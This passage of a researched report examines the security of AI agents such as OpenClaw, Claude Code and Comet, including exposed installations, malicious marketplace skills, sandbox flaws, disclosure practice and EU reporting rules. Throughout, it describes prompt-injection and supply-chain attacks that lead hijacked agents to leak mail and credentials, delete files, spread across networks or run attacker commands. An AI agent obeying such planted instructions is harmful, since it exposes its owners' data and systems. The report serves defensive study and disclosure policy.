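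O'Reilly traced the problem to the gateway's automatic approval of any connection from its own machine. Some owners had placed the gateway behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives internet traffic and passes it on. All of that traffic then appeared to come from the machine itself, so the gateway approved every connection.

The security firm SecurityScorecard got a much higher count that month. It first searched for the control panel's page title and found 24,034 installations, then searched for the page's icon and found 40,214. These shared 28,663 internet addresses, and 23,505 of them had an active control panel. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the firm blamed widespread misconfiguration.

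| When | Who counted, and how | Exposed installations | Open to takeover through known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Shodan search (Mynavi News) | 4,765 | Not given |
| February 2026 | SecurityScorecard, by page title (Techzine) | 24,034 | Not given |
| February 2026 | SecurityScorecard, by page icon (Techzine) | 40,214 | 12,812 |
| Late March 2026 | Live checks cited in *ASTELD* | Over 500,000 | Over 15,000 |

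The March figure is hard to assess. *ASTELD* repeats it from other sources and also gives OpenClaw about three million monthly users in late April. If both numbers are right, there was one exposed installation for every six users. That seems high, though some people may run several copies or abandon old ones. An exposed gateway may still require a password, so the number of installations known to be open to takeover is the better measure of danger, and it rose far less than the total.

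Accounts also differ on how much the software itself was to blame. Techzine reports that OpenClaw accepted connections from anywhere by default. TechRadar and *ASTELD* report that by default it accepted them only from the same machine. If the second account is right, most owners of exposed installations had changed a setting or installed the program in an unusual way.

### The ClawHub campaign

In early 2026, a person needed only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old to publish a skill on ClawHub. ClawHub did not check the publisher's identity or require anyone to review the skill first.

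Koi Security began examining the marketplace in late January and announced on 1 February that it had found a coordinated malware campaign. The Chinese security company Antiy continued the investigation. By 5 February, it had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677, according to Li and colleagues.

The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated the download counts to make them rank higher. People who installed them got programs that stole saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys to their AI accounts. Popularity was one of the few signs of quality users could check, and it was easy to fake. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on skills, reports that the marketplace's most downloaded skill had been boosted by 4,000 false downloads and contained nine security flaws.

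Other counts of malicious skills are lower. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), Koi found 341 among the 2,857 skills it checked, or 12%, and later raised its total to 824 as the marketplace grew. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed only 76, counting copies of the same skill separately, but its researchers checked each one by hand and did not have time to examine everything their scanner flagged. None of these figures measures how many people installed a malicious skill.

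The attackers needed permission to supply software to other people's agents, and ClawHub gave it to nearly everyone. The campaign did not depend on OpenClaw's readable code or its price. An open-source project could review every add-on before release, and a company selling a closed agent for $200 a month could still run a marketplace like ClawHub.

Charging publishers a fee would probably not have stopped the campaign. At $20 per account, twelve accounts would have cost $240, or about 20 cents per malicious skill. A limit on how many skills a new account could publish would have been a bigger obstacle, since one account published 57% of the malicious skills.

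ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, after early findings described by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. For some victims, removing the skill was not enough, because a few skills had set up a scheduled task that kept the attacker's connection open.

Malicious skills were still on the marketplace two months later. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) examined all 66,157 skills available on 20 April. Its software flagged 2,473 as suspicious, and the researchers ran and reviewed those, confirming 627 as malicious. That is just under 1%, far below Koi's 12%, though the two teams used different methods and the marketplace had grown more than twentyfold. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in the public registry, all labelled malicious or suspicious. The cleanup seems to have worked eventually, but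 nobody knows how many people installed the other 604 skills before the cleanup.

A skill can also change its behaviour after it passes a scan. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security published a skill that contained nothing harmful and told the agent to consult an outside web page. Once people had installed it, the researchers put new instructions on that page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. Li and colleagues report that every scanner used on the skill had cleared it.

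### Comparing agents with public code

Pirch and colleagues compared four agents with public code: OpenClaw; IronClaw, a security-focused rewrite; Nanobot, whose core has fewer than 6,000 lines of code; and Nvidia's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

All four agents used the same open-weight model, each with its own recommended settings. The researchers tried 16 attacks, up to three times each, and restored the machine to the same state before every test. A monitor in the operating system recorded whether the attacker reached their goal. In 11 of the attacks, the attacker was another person who could message the agent. The other five used a malicious skill.

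The table shows how many attacks succeeded, out of those that could apply to each agent.

| Attacker's aim | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run injected or newly downloaded commands | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Reach other users' data, other skills or the agent's memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Reach protected files, settings or passwords | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
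| Send messages or fetch web pages without permission | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Alter logs or evade the security audit | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| All attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

All four agents have public code, so that cannot explain these differences. Comparing OpenClaw with NemoClaw is especially useful because both run the same agent. Nvidia's container stopped five attacks that worked on OpenClaw alone, including the theft of stored passwords and changes to the program's own files. IronClaw did well partly because four of the attacks relied on features it lacks.

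Steinberger's rule of one trusted person per agent is a reasonable answer to some of the 11 attacks by other people in the chat. It does not cover the five that used a malicious skill, all of which worked on OpenClaw. In an earlier paper, *Agents of Chaos*, 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents. Steinberger has also criticised that paper, because the researchers had switched off OpenClaw's guardrails. Pirch and colleagues kept the recommended settings, so that objection does not apply to their work.

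The researchers repeated the tests on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, and most of the attacks still worked, some after rewording. They had designed the attacks to test the software rather than the model's resistance to planted text, so the choice of model may still matter.

### Company versions of OpenClaw

Several Chinese companies sell or host their own versions of OpenClaw. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six products on 205 tasks that an attacker might want done, such as scanning a network or copying out private files. OpenClaw itself carried out 19% of them. Among the versions offered as cloud services, the rate was 16% for MaxClaw, 30% for ArkClaw and 41% for KimiClaw. Two versions that run on the user's own computer had the highest rates, 50% for AutoClaw and 55% for QClaw.

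A company's packaging therefore did not reliably make the agent safer. But the ranking is hard to interpret because the products used different models. OpenClaw's 19% comes from a test with GPT-5.4 mini, which refused many of the most obviously dangerous requests.

A fairer comparison is between OpenClaw and KimiClaw when both used the same model, Kimi K2.5. KimiClaw carried out 67% of the tasks that involved spreading to other machines on a network, compared with 8% for OpenClaw. But OpenClaw carried out 20% of the tasks that involved sending out stolen data, and KimiClaw carried out none. The 13 categories had only about 16 tasks each on average, so a few results could change these rates a lot. Wang and colleagues attribute KimiClaw's higher rates to software that lets the agent continue through more steps with fewer checks.

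These tests measured how readily an agent carries out harmful tasks. They indicate how much damage a hijacker could do, but not how often planted text would succeed in hijacking the agent.

### IBM's tests of closed products

Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research tested two proprietary agent products in 2025 and found the same kinds of weakness that others had reported in open ones. If secret code and company reviews made agents much safer, professional testers should have found fewer basic mistakes in closed products.

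The first was an assistant that helps programmers fix bugs in GitHub projects. When a project's owner tagged a bug report, the assistant read it, examined a copy of the code and proposed a fix. IBM's team put instructions in a bug report that were invisible on the web page but present in the text the assistant received. An outsider could use this method to make the assistant propose a harmful change to the project's code.

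The team also took control of the server that ran the assistant, because some of the few commands the developers had allowed could start other programs. The team could then reach storage that held copies of the projects registered with the service. A single attack could have exposed the code of many customers, whereas a similar flaw in a self-hosted agent would usually expose one owner's files.

The second product let customers build their own agents and run code on the company's servers. The testers gained access to the underlying system and found files left from earlier sessions and internal certificates, so one customer might have been able to read another's files.

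IBM's team had access to the GitHub assistant's code. The team reports that this access saved time but was not necessary, because a determined outsider could have learned much the same by using the product.

Public availability helped attackers more directly. Anyone could install the assistant on their own project, and it posted a detailed comment about what it had done even when an attack failed. An attacker could study these comments, revise the hidden text and use the improved version on a more valuable project. A paywall or vetting would have made this kind of testing harder but would not have fixed the server.

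The developers had relied heavily on the owner's consent. They told IBM that anyone who tagged a report agreed to whatever the assistant then did, although the owner could not see the hidden text. The company's monitoring also missed the attack because the activity came from its own trusted servers.

The two tests found some well-known mistakes that private code and formal reviews had not removed. They cannot show whether closed agents have more or fewer flaws than open ones, because there were only two tests and the products, which IBM does not name, may not be typical.

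### What would remain in a closed product

If Steinberger had kept OpenClaw's code secret but changed nothing else, he would have slowed both attackers and helpful outsiders, as with other software. Attackers could still have installed the program to learn where it stores its passwords.

The exposed gateways would have remained too, because owners would still have configured their own machines. A hosted service would have removed this exposure and let the developer update every copy at once. Owners who host their own copies often update slowly, and SecurityScorecard found that most exposed installations were running versions older than the January fixes. But a hosted service also puts many customers' data in one place, which made the flaws IBM found more serious.

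A closed assistant that reads mail, runs commands and sends messages needs much the same broad permissions as an open-source one. Its developer could isolate it from the rest of the computer, but open-source projects can do this too, as Nvidia did with NemoClaw.

Closed agents share the marketplace problem. Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025, and dozens of products now use it, including closed ones such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot. OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins, an earlier kind of add-on, had a stricter marketplace. OpenAI reviewed each plugin before publication, and the plugin's code ran on its maker's server instead of the user's computer. These limits made plugins safer but less useful. Few people adopted them, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024.

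OpenClaw's rapid growth is the one cause that an access restriction would have addressed directly. The project had 60,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, on 2 February and 190,000 ten days later. According to *ASTELD*, it had no security team then and did not require anyone to review new skills. A waiting list would have given the developers time to find the gateway's problems while few people were using it. But an open-source project can't enforce a waiting list once it has published its code, because anyone can run a copy. A closed product that grew as fast without a waiting list would have had the same trouble.

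### What the project has changed

OpenClaw's developers have since worked on most of these problems. In February 2026, OpenClaw appointed O'Reilly, who had exposed the unprotected control panels, as its lead security adviser. The project wrote down which threats it intends to protect against so maintainers could reject invalid reports faster. It moved features out of the core program into optional plugins, which leaves less code for an attacker to target. Steinberger used to publish releases alone but now works on them with a second person, and automated tests check each proposed change.

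The Chinese technology company Tencent pays for full-time maintainers who work on the project's security and on ClawHub. OpenAI, where Steinberger now works, provides its tool for finding flaws. A Tencent laboratory reported that OpenClaw did not properly check whether packages from ClawHub had been altered, and the developers fixed this in April, according to OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software.

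Steinberger argues that OpenClaw became safer quickly because it was open. Outsiders did find and help fix many flaws, which supports his argument. But OpenClaw was also one of the most popular projects on GitHub, and large companies had their own reasons to support it. A small open-source agent would probably not get the same help.

Stricter checks on ClawHub have created more work for its team, which closed more than 700 moderation cases in a single month. About 460 of these were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged. The scanner is also limited because it examines a skill's files without running the skill, according to a May label on ClawHub's *Audit OpenClaw Security* (2026).

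The security firm Trail of Bits later audited OpenClaw and confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical. The developers have fixed every flaw that needed action, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). Some flaws arose because the agent checked its permissions at the start of a long task and did not detect when the owner later withdrew them.

OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default. It also stores passwords and keys unencrypted, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Register. Owners who keep the default settings therefore get the new version's fixes but not the kind of isolation that stopped most attacks on NemoClaw's protected files and passwords.

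## How flaws are fixed and disclosed in hosted and self-hosted agents

A hosted agent runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can fix a flaw for everyone at once. OpenClaw runs on many thousands of separate machines, and each stays vulnerable until its owner installs the fix.

### One change for every customer

A developer can fix a hosted agent quickly. When US government testers found two software flaws in ChatGPT agent, OpenAI fixed them within one business day, and customers did not have to do anything. But customers can't speed up a slow developer. Perplexity's first fix for Comet was incomplete, and Cognition left a report about Devin unanswered for four months.

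Because customers have nothing to install, the developer of a hosted agent can fix a flaw without telling anyone. But if the agent sent someone's password to a thief before the fix, the thief still has it, and the owner may not know to change it unless the developer tells them.

Some products fall between hosted and self-hosted agents. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, runs on the user's own computer, but Anthropic normally updates it automatically. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24053* (2026) describes a flaw that let Claude Code write files outside its permitted folder. Users with automatic updates already had the fix when the notice appeared, and the notice advised everyone else to update.

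### Owners who don't update

An open-source project can keep a flaw report private while it writes the fix. OpenClaw's developers used private advisories for the 24 flaws that Trail of Bits confirmed, according to ClawBeat. They put the fixes into both the newest version and a long-term version, which suits owners who want repairs without new features.

Once the project releases a fix, anyone can read it. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected the 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. For 472 of them, the researchers found the exact change that fixed the flaw, so they could look up the code from just before it. They did this to build test cases, but an attacker could follow the same steps to find weaknesses in an outdated copy.

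Nobody seems to have measured directly how fast OpenClaw's owners update. The best available clue is the name shown on their control panels. The project changed its name from Clawdbot to Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and to OpenClaw on 29 January, the day the developers fixed the one-click takeover flaw, so a panel with an older name almost certainly lacks the fix. Two security companies, Hunt.io and SecurityScorecard, counted the names on panels they could reach from the internet. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) reports Hunt.io's counts, and *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026) reviews SecurityScorecard's scan.

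| Name on the control panel | Hunt.io, 3 February | SecurityScorecard, 9 February |
|---|---|---|
| Clawdbot | 68.9% | 39.5% |
| Moltbot | 22.3% | 38.5% |
| OpenClaw | 8.8% | 22.0% |

About 91% of the panels in the first scan had an old name, compared with 78% in the second, six days later and 11 days after the fix. This 13-point drop is not a reliable measure of how many owners updated. The share called Moltbot rose between the scans, although the project had already stopped using that name, so the two companies probably found different sets of machines. New owners were also installing the current version every day, which lowers the share of old copies even if no existing owner updates.

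Old copies also lacked a change made on 26 January, when the developers tightened a check that stops the gateway from accepting outside connections without a password or token. The same review explains why accounts of OpenClaw's default settings differ. The ordinary installation accepts connections only from its own machine, but a common version packaged for Docker, the container software, also accepts them from the network.

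For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year to find copies of Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. They followed individual machines for long enough to distinguish updates from newly added machines. For five published flaws, they checked what had happened by February 2026 to each internet address that had been running a version without the fix. Only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses had upgraded, while 30% to 65% had disappeared.

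The share of outdated copies still fell for most of the flaws. For a flaw that let outsiders bypass the login check, it fell from 61% to 41% in two months, mainly because old machines disappeared and new ones ran newer software. For another, it rose from 7.88% to 9.27% as people kept setting up a version from 2024.

These figures probably make owners look more careless than they are. Someone who updated Ollama and took it off the public internet would count as having disappeared, as would someone whose address changed. People who leave Ollama open to the internet may also be less careful than other owners. Ollama is not an agent, but if owners of exposed OpenClaw copies behave at all similarly, many of the copies that were vulnerable in February 2026 stayed vulnerable until someone switched them off.

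### How soon attackers follow

The one-click flaw became public on 3 February, five days after the fix, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. On 9 February, the security company Tenable changed its entry for the flaws fixed in version 2026.1.29, *OpenClaw / Clawdbot / Moltbot < 2026.1.29 多個弱點* (2026), from no known exploits to exploits available. Attackers therefore had working exploits within 11 days of the fix, while most of the exposed copies that the scans found still ran old versions. The university knew of no confirmed widespread attacks when it wrote its notice.

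Organised criminals who run botnets, networks of hijacked machines, now exploit some flaws within hours of disclosure, according to *The Industrialization of Botnets* by Verma, Patel and Dulude. All three work for a company that sells protection against attacks, and their examples are mostly devices such as routers. But an exposed OpenClaw gateway is the same kind of target, because an attacker can find it with an automated scan.

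When owners update slowly, many more of them are exposed if attackers can quickly turn a fix into an attack. Suppose that each week, half of the owners who haven't updated yet do so. If attackers need 11 days, about 34% of owners are still exposed when the attack is ready, compared with about 91% if attackers need one day.

AI will probably shorten the time further. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) studies how well AI agents can recreate known Linux kernel flaws from the published repairs. AI also helps developers write the repairs. Another *SoK* review, on language models in security research, concludes that agents can now find, confirm and patch real flaws without human help. OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair service for selected partners, had to withdraw only 0.53% of its fixes. Faster repairs help a hosted product's customers immediately, but they add to the updates that owners of self-hosted software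 have yet to install.

### The Claude Code sandbox

Anthropic's handling of two flaws in Claude Code shows what users lose when a developer discloses too little. Claude Code's network sandbox lets the agent's commands contact only websites the user has approved. If planted text hijacks the agent, the sandbox should stop it from sending stolen data to the attacker.

The sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025. The first flaw allowed access to every website when a user approved none, intending to block them all. Anthropic fixed this on 26 November and described the change in the release notes as a repair to how the software looks up web addresses, without mentioning security.

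The second flaw affected users who had approved all addresses under a domain such as google.com. The sandbox and the operating system read certain malformed addresses differently, so the sandbox could approve what looked like a Google site while the computer connected to the attacker's site.

Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, reported the second flaw on 3 April 2026. The Register's *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) credits Guan with finding the first flaw too, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* credits another researcher.

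Anthropic closed Guan's report of the second flaw as a duplicate. It says its own security team had already found the flaw, and that it put the fix in a public code repository on 27 March and shipped it in Claude Code on 31 March. Guan places the fix in a version released in April, but told Lyons he did not dispute Anthropic's timeline. On either account, the flaw lasted more than five months.

Guan objects that Anthropic published no advisory for the second flaw, gave it no public number and left it out of the release notes. The first flaw got a number, but it was filed under the software library that contains the sandbox. Guan asked for a separate number for Claude Code, and Anthropic refused, saying "The root cause is in the library." Filing the flaw under the library is defensible, but few Claude Code users would know to look there.

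Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that anyone could view the fix. This weakens the usual argument for patching silently, that attackers learn nothing from the patch. An attacker watching the repository could have studied the fix for four days before it reached Claude Code's users. Those users had no reason to watch the repository, so they were the least likely to find out about it.

With an advisory, users who had relied on the sandbox could have checked for unexpected connections and replaced the passwords and keys on their machines, in addition to updating. Guan argues that a broken sandbox is worse than none, because users without one at least know they are unprotected.

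The harm may have been small, because an attacker would have needed to hijack the agent first and only some settings were vulnerable. OECD's *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data*, an AI-written entry in an incident database, notes no confirmed attack, but few victims would have looked for signs of an attack without a warning.

Anthropic does publish advisories and numbers for other Claude Code flaws, including the file-writing flaw from February. *Claude Code below 2.1.251* (rulestack, 2026) reports that a later sandbox flaw also had its own number by November 2026. The two cases Guan criticises are therefore exceptions to a practice Anthropic already had, or perhaps came while that practice was still developing.

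### When the developer sees no flaw

A report doesn't lead to a fix if the developer decides that it doesn't describe a security problem. In October 2025, LayerX published CometJacking, an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser that required no password. The attacker hid instructions in a web link. When the user clicked it, Comet searched its memory or a connected service such as Gmail and sent what it found to the attacker. Perplexity replied that this posed no security risk, according to *Researchers Warn of “CometJacking” Vulnerability in Perplexity’s AI Browser* (2025), a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team.

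If the attack worked as LayerX described, Perplexity's reply is hard to accept, because one click would have sent private mail to a stranger. ThaiCERT does not give Perplexity's reasons. Comet's users could not check LayerX's account by reading the code, because the parts that Perplexity added to the browser are closed source.

Developers sometimes have better reasons for rejecting a report. In March 2026, the security company Armadin told Anthropic that it could break out of the sandbox in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Anthropic replied within four days that the finding did not qualify, because the attacker must already be able to run programs on the victim's computer. Armadin published anyway in July, as SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports. Outsiders can judge Anthropic's reason for themselves. An attacker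 who already controls the computer gains less from the flaw, but a company that expected the sandbox to contain such an attacker might still want it fixed.

### Why prompt injection fits coordinated disclosure badly

Two assumptions behind coordinated disclosure hold poorly for prompt injection: that a developer can repair the flaw before the deadline, and that publishing it is then fairly safe.

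A reworded attack may still work after a fix, so whoever finds a flaw has to choose between publishing while people are still at risk and waiting for a complete fix that may never come. Fixes are also hard to check, because an attack that used to work four times in ten may fail the first few retests by chance.

One attack may also work on several companies' products. Guan's earlier method, which he called Comment and Control, hijacked tools from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The finder of an ordinary flaw in one product negotiates with one developer, but in this case the first developer to publish a detailed account could expose the customers of the other two. Attacks can also affect developers whose products the finder has never tested.

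Publishing the text of a successful prompt injection also gives attackers a working exploit, since anyone can copy it. A notice about an ordinary flaw can name the faulty component without showing attackers how to exploit it. Leaving out the text of a prompt injection protects users, but it also stops other developers from testing their products against it.

### Gray Swan's staged release

Gray Swan faced this problem in 8,648 cases after its contest. Dziemian and colleagues describe a compromise that gave each group a different part of the data.

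| Who | What they received |
|---|---|
| Anyone | The test scenarios and scoring software, and 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL but on no closed model |
| Developers that took part | All attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
| The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Everything |

The 95 public attacks are about 1% of all successful attacks and roughly a third of the 276 Qwen3 VL attacks that the researchers replayed on other models.

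The arrangement protects users of closed models well but adds some risk for people who run Qwen3 VL. Its developer, Alibaba, can train a more resistant version but can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. An open-weight model thus has the same updating problem as OpenClaw. Gray Swan may have judged that the added risk to Qwen3 VL's users was small, since anyone can already attack the model as often as they like.

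Companies that build agents on other developers' models benefit less from the release. They can use the public scenarios to test their filters and permission checks, but unless they took part in the contest, they have to write most of the attacks themselves. Contestants still know the attacks they wrote, so the release controls only what Gray Swan itself shares.

### When disclosure helps defenders more

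*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a 2004 paper by the law professor Peter Swire, compares how much a piece of information would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. If it would help defenders a lot and attackers little, publishing it improves security. In the reverse case, as with the route of a military convoy, secrecy is better. If it would help both a lot, Swire suggests sharing it only with people who can use it for defence, which is roughly what Gray Swan did. If it would help neither, disclosing it makes little difference to security.

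Swire also explains why secrecy works worse for software than for physical defences. A hidden trap can stop the first intruder, but it is less useful once intruders can try many times, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. Secrecy regains some value if the defender changes the trap between attempts. Attackers can probe a widely sold program thousands of times at little risk, so its secrets tend not to last.

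The model is easy to apply to the two ChatGPT agent flaws that the US government team combined with a hijacking, and to OpenClaw's one-click flaw, although Swire was not writing about AI agents.

| Moment of disclosure | Help to attackers | Help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, before the fix | High | Low, since customers can only stop using it |
| ChatGPT agent, after the fix | Low | Moderate, since customers can check for theft and other developers can look for similar flaws |
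| OpenClaw, before the fix | High | Moderate, since owners can switch it off or change the code |
| OpenClaw, after the fix | High against owners who have not updated, but the public fix already gives much of it away | High, since owners must act to be safe |

Both developers should therefore keep quiet until they have a fix. Once OpenAI had fixed its flaws, attackers could no longer exploit them anywhere, so it had little security reason to stay silent, and it published an account. A hosted developer that says nothing after a fix is mostly protecting its reputation.

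Deciding what to disclose after a fix is harder for OpenClaw. Publishing full details speeds up attacks on everyone who has not updated, but saying nothing gives those owners no reason to hurry. The project could first announce only that the update is urgent, then explain the flaw some days later. This would delay less skilled attackers, though anyone able to read the code change could still work out the flaw.

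The low rating for ChatGPT agent after the fix depends on the fix being complete. If a planted text also works on other companies' agents, it remains very useful to attackers after one developer has dealt with it, so it is better to share it with a limited group than to publish it.

### Public numbers

In March 2026, the Western Australian government's security centre (WASOC) listed six OpenClaw flaws by their numbers in the public CVE catalogue and told administrators which version fixed them all (*OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Scanning tools use the same numbers to find outdated copies.

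This system was developed around software that customers install, and for years the catalogue mostly left out flaws in online services. Its current rules allow numbers for flaws in products that exist only on the developer's servers, but the developer usually decides whether to assign one. Microsoft promised in 2024 to number critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to take any action. It did so in June 2025 for a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, that let attackers extract private data using a planted email.

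Hosted agents can therefore receive public numbers, but many of their flaws never do.

### The EU's reporting duties

European law now limits this silence in some cases. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the European Union to report flaws in their products that they learn attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning this, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also tell affected users about the flaw and what they can do. These duties apply even to products that were already on sale when the duties took effect.

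The Act covers a browser or extension that people install and the developer's servers it needs to work. It probably doesn't cover an agent that customers use only through a website, though other EU rules on cloud services and stolen personal data may apply.

Open-source projects have lighter duties. Volunteers who publish code without any commercial activity are exempt. An organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use counts as a "steward". It has to report exploited flaws to the extent that it takes part in the development, but it does not face fines. The foundation that OpenClaw announced in February 2026 might qualify as a steward, depending on what it does. A company that sells its own version of OpenClaw in the EU is a manufacturer with full duties, even though others wrote most of the code.

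The September rules apply only to flaws that someone has exploited. No such attack is known in the Claude Code case, so the rules would probably not have changed it. A broader duty begins on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to publish information about the flaws they have fixed, including which products each one affects and how serious it is. They may delay this until users have had a chance to install the fix. Fines under the Act start on the same date.

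These rules are hard to apply to prompt injection. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough that an agent's tendency to follow planted instructions might count. If it does, a single confirmed hijacking could trigger the 24-hour reporting deadline. A developer could meet that deadline and the next one, but the due date of the final report depends on having a remedy. The definition does not make clear whether a filter that stops most versions of the attack counts as a remedy.

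## Recorded attacks on agents and whether restricted products were hit less

Reports required by the Cyber Resilience Act go to the authorities, so the public still learns about attacks on agents from web scans, developers' own accounts and the press. These sources describe thousands of planted instructions but few confirmed losses. Most of the confirmed cases involve software that anyone could use. This is weak evidence in favour of restrictions, because such software also has most of the users.

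### Planted instructions on the public web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) describe one of the first large searches for planted instructions. They used an archive of web pages from October 2025, the month Comet became free. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the archive, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of these attacks, then reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

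Results from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 instructions. More than half were meant to make an AI system produce nonsense or otherwise fail. About 4,100 prohibited the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were meant to extract data, including nine meant to extract the system's own instructions.

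The instructions also rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages that contained the instructions, and the models followed them in at most 8% of tests, a rate recorded for smaller models reading plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

Few of the people who wrote the instructions seem to have had a particular product in mind. About half of the instructions were in headers, the data that a server sends before a page, and about 96% of the instructions in headers had labels meant for AI systems in general. Headers that named ChatGPT or OpenAI were rare. Restricting access to one agent would not have discouraged people who were writing for all of them.

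Google found mostly pranks and experiments in the same archive. It reported a 32% rise in malicious instructions but published no totals, so the rise could mean a handful of extra pages or thousands. Google and Khodayari's team both searched for known phrases on pages that a crawler can reach, which excludes email and most social media. Chen and colleagues examined pages that one company's browser agent had read and found about 58,000 with working instructions, six times as many as Khodayari's team found in the archive. The methods differ, but agents may well encounter more attacks than these archive searches found.

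Security companies have found more serious attempts. In March 2026, Unit 42 described a scam advertisement with 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it, along with 12 other live cases. In its wider monitoring, 14.2% of the instructions were meant to destroy data and 6.2% to obtain unauthorised payments. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad reviewer. The scammers who asked agents to pay for a fake software licence may also have earned nothing from it. Their cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none matched the amount on the page, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*.

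*Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, as of April, neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, Forcepoint had found the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tools. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for these attacks by August, so the companies' web scans may already understate the threat.

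A planted instruction can also come from a legitimate company. On 2 December 2026, the Chinese provider Alibaba Cloud confirmed that its servers had answered some requests from AI agents with a prompt asking for details of the user's computer, including the user's login name and email address, the agent's model and tools, and the instructions it was working under. A developer had noticed the prompt after about an hour of normal use. Alibaba Cloud called this a measure against automated abuse and promised to stop sending such prompts. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) found no sign that any agent had sent the data, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any.

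### Confirmed incidents

Most incidents that developers have confirmed began with the software supply chain, meaning the packages and updates that programmers install, rather than with a web page.

In July 2025, someone used an access token with excessive permissions to add malicious code to Amazon Q Developer, a programming assistant. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* reports that the extension was free and had nearly a million installations, and that the added code included a prompt to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon unknowingly released the altered extension four days later. A syntax error stopped the code from running, so it changed nothing on customers' systems, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025).

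Cline, an open-source programming agent, had a similar narrow escape in February 2026. Its developers used an agent running on Claude to sort the reports that anyone can post on the project's GitHub page, and they let it run commands. A stranger could hijack that agent through a report's title and, after several more steps, obtain the keys for publishing new versions of Cline. The researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January, but the developers did not act until he published it on 9 February, according to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026). They removed the agent within 30 minutes but cancelled the wrong key. Eight days later, somebody used the exposed key to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw.

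StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads in the roughly eight hours before Cline's developers replaced that version. Rizwan says that nobody took any user data and that OpenClaw poses no security risk. The second claim understates the risk, given the flaws in OpenClaw that month. StepSecurity calls the installation a persistent backdoor because OpenClaw keeps running after the user removes Cline.

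Later supply-chain attacks reached more people. In March 2026, attackers put a backdoor into LiteLLM, a package that connects many agent frameworks to language models. Programmers downloaded the package nearly 47,000 times in three hours, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). In May and June, self-spreading malware infected hundreds of packages and misused the configuration files of programming agents, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that OpenAI confirmed the attackers had compromised two employees' devices and stolen a small number of credentials. In July, five months after the ClawHub campaign affected a single marketplace, a campaign using malicious skills reached more than 1.7 million installations and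 stole cloud credentials and other keys from programmers' machines, according to Li and colleagues.

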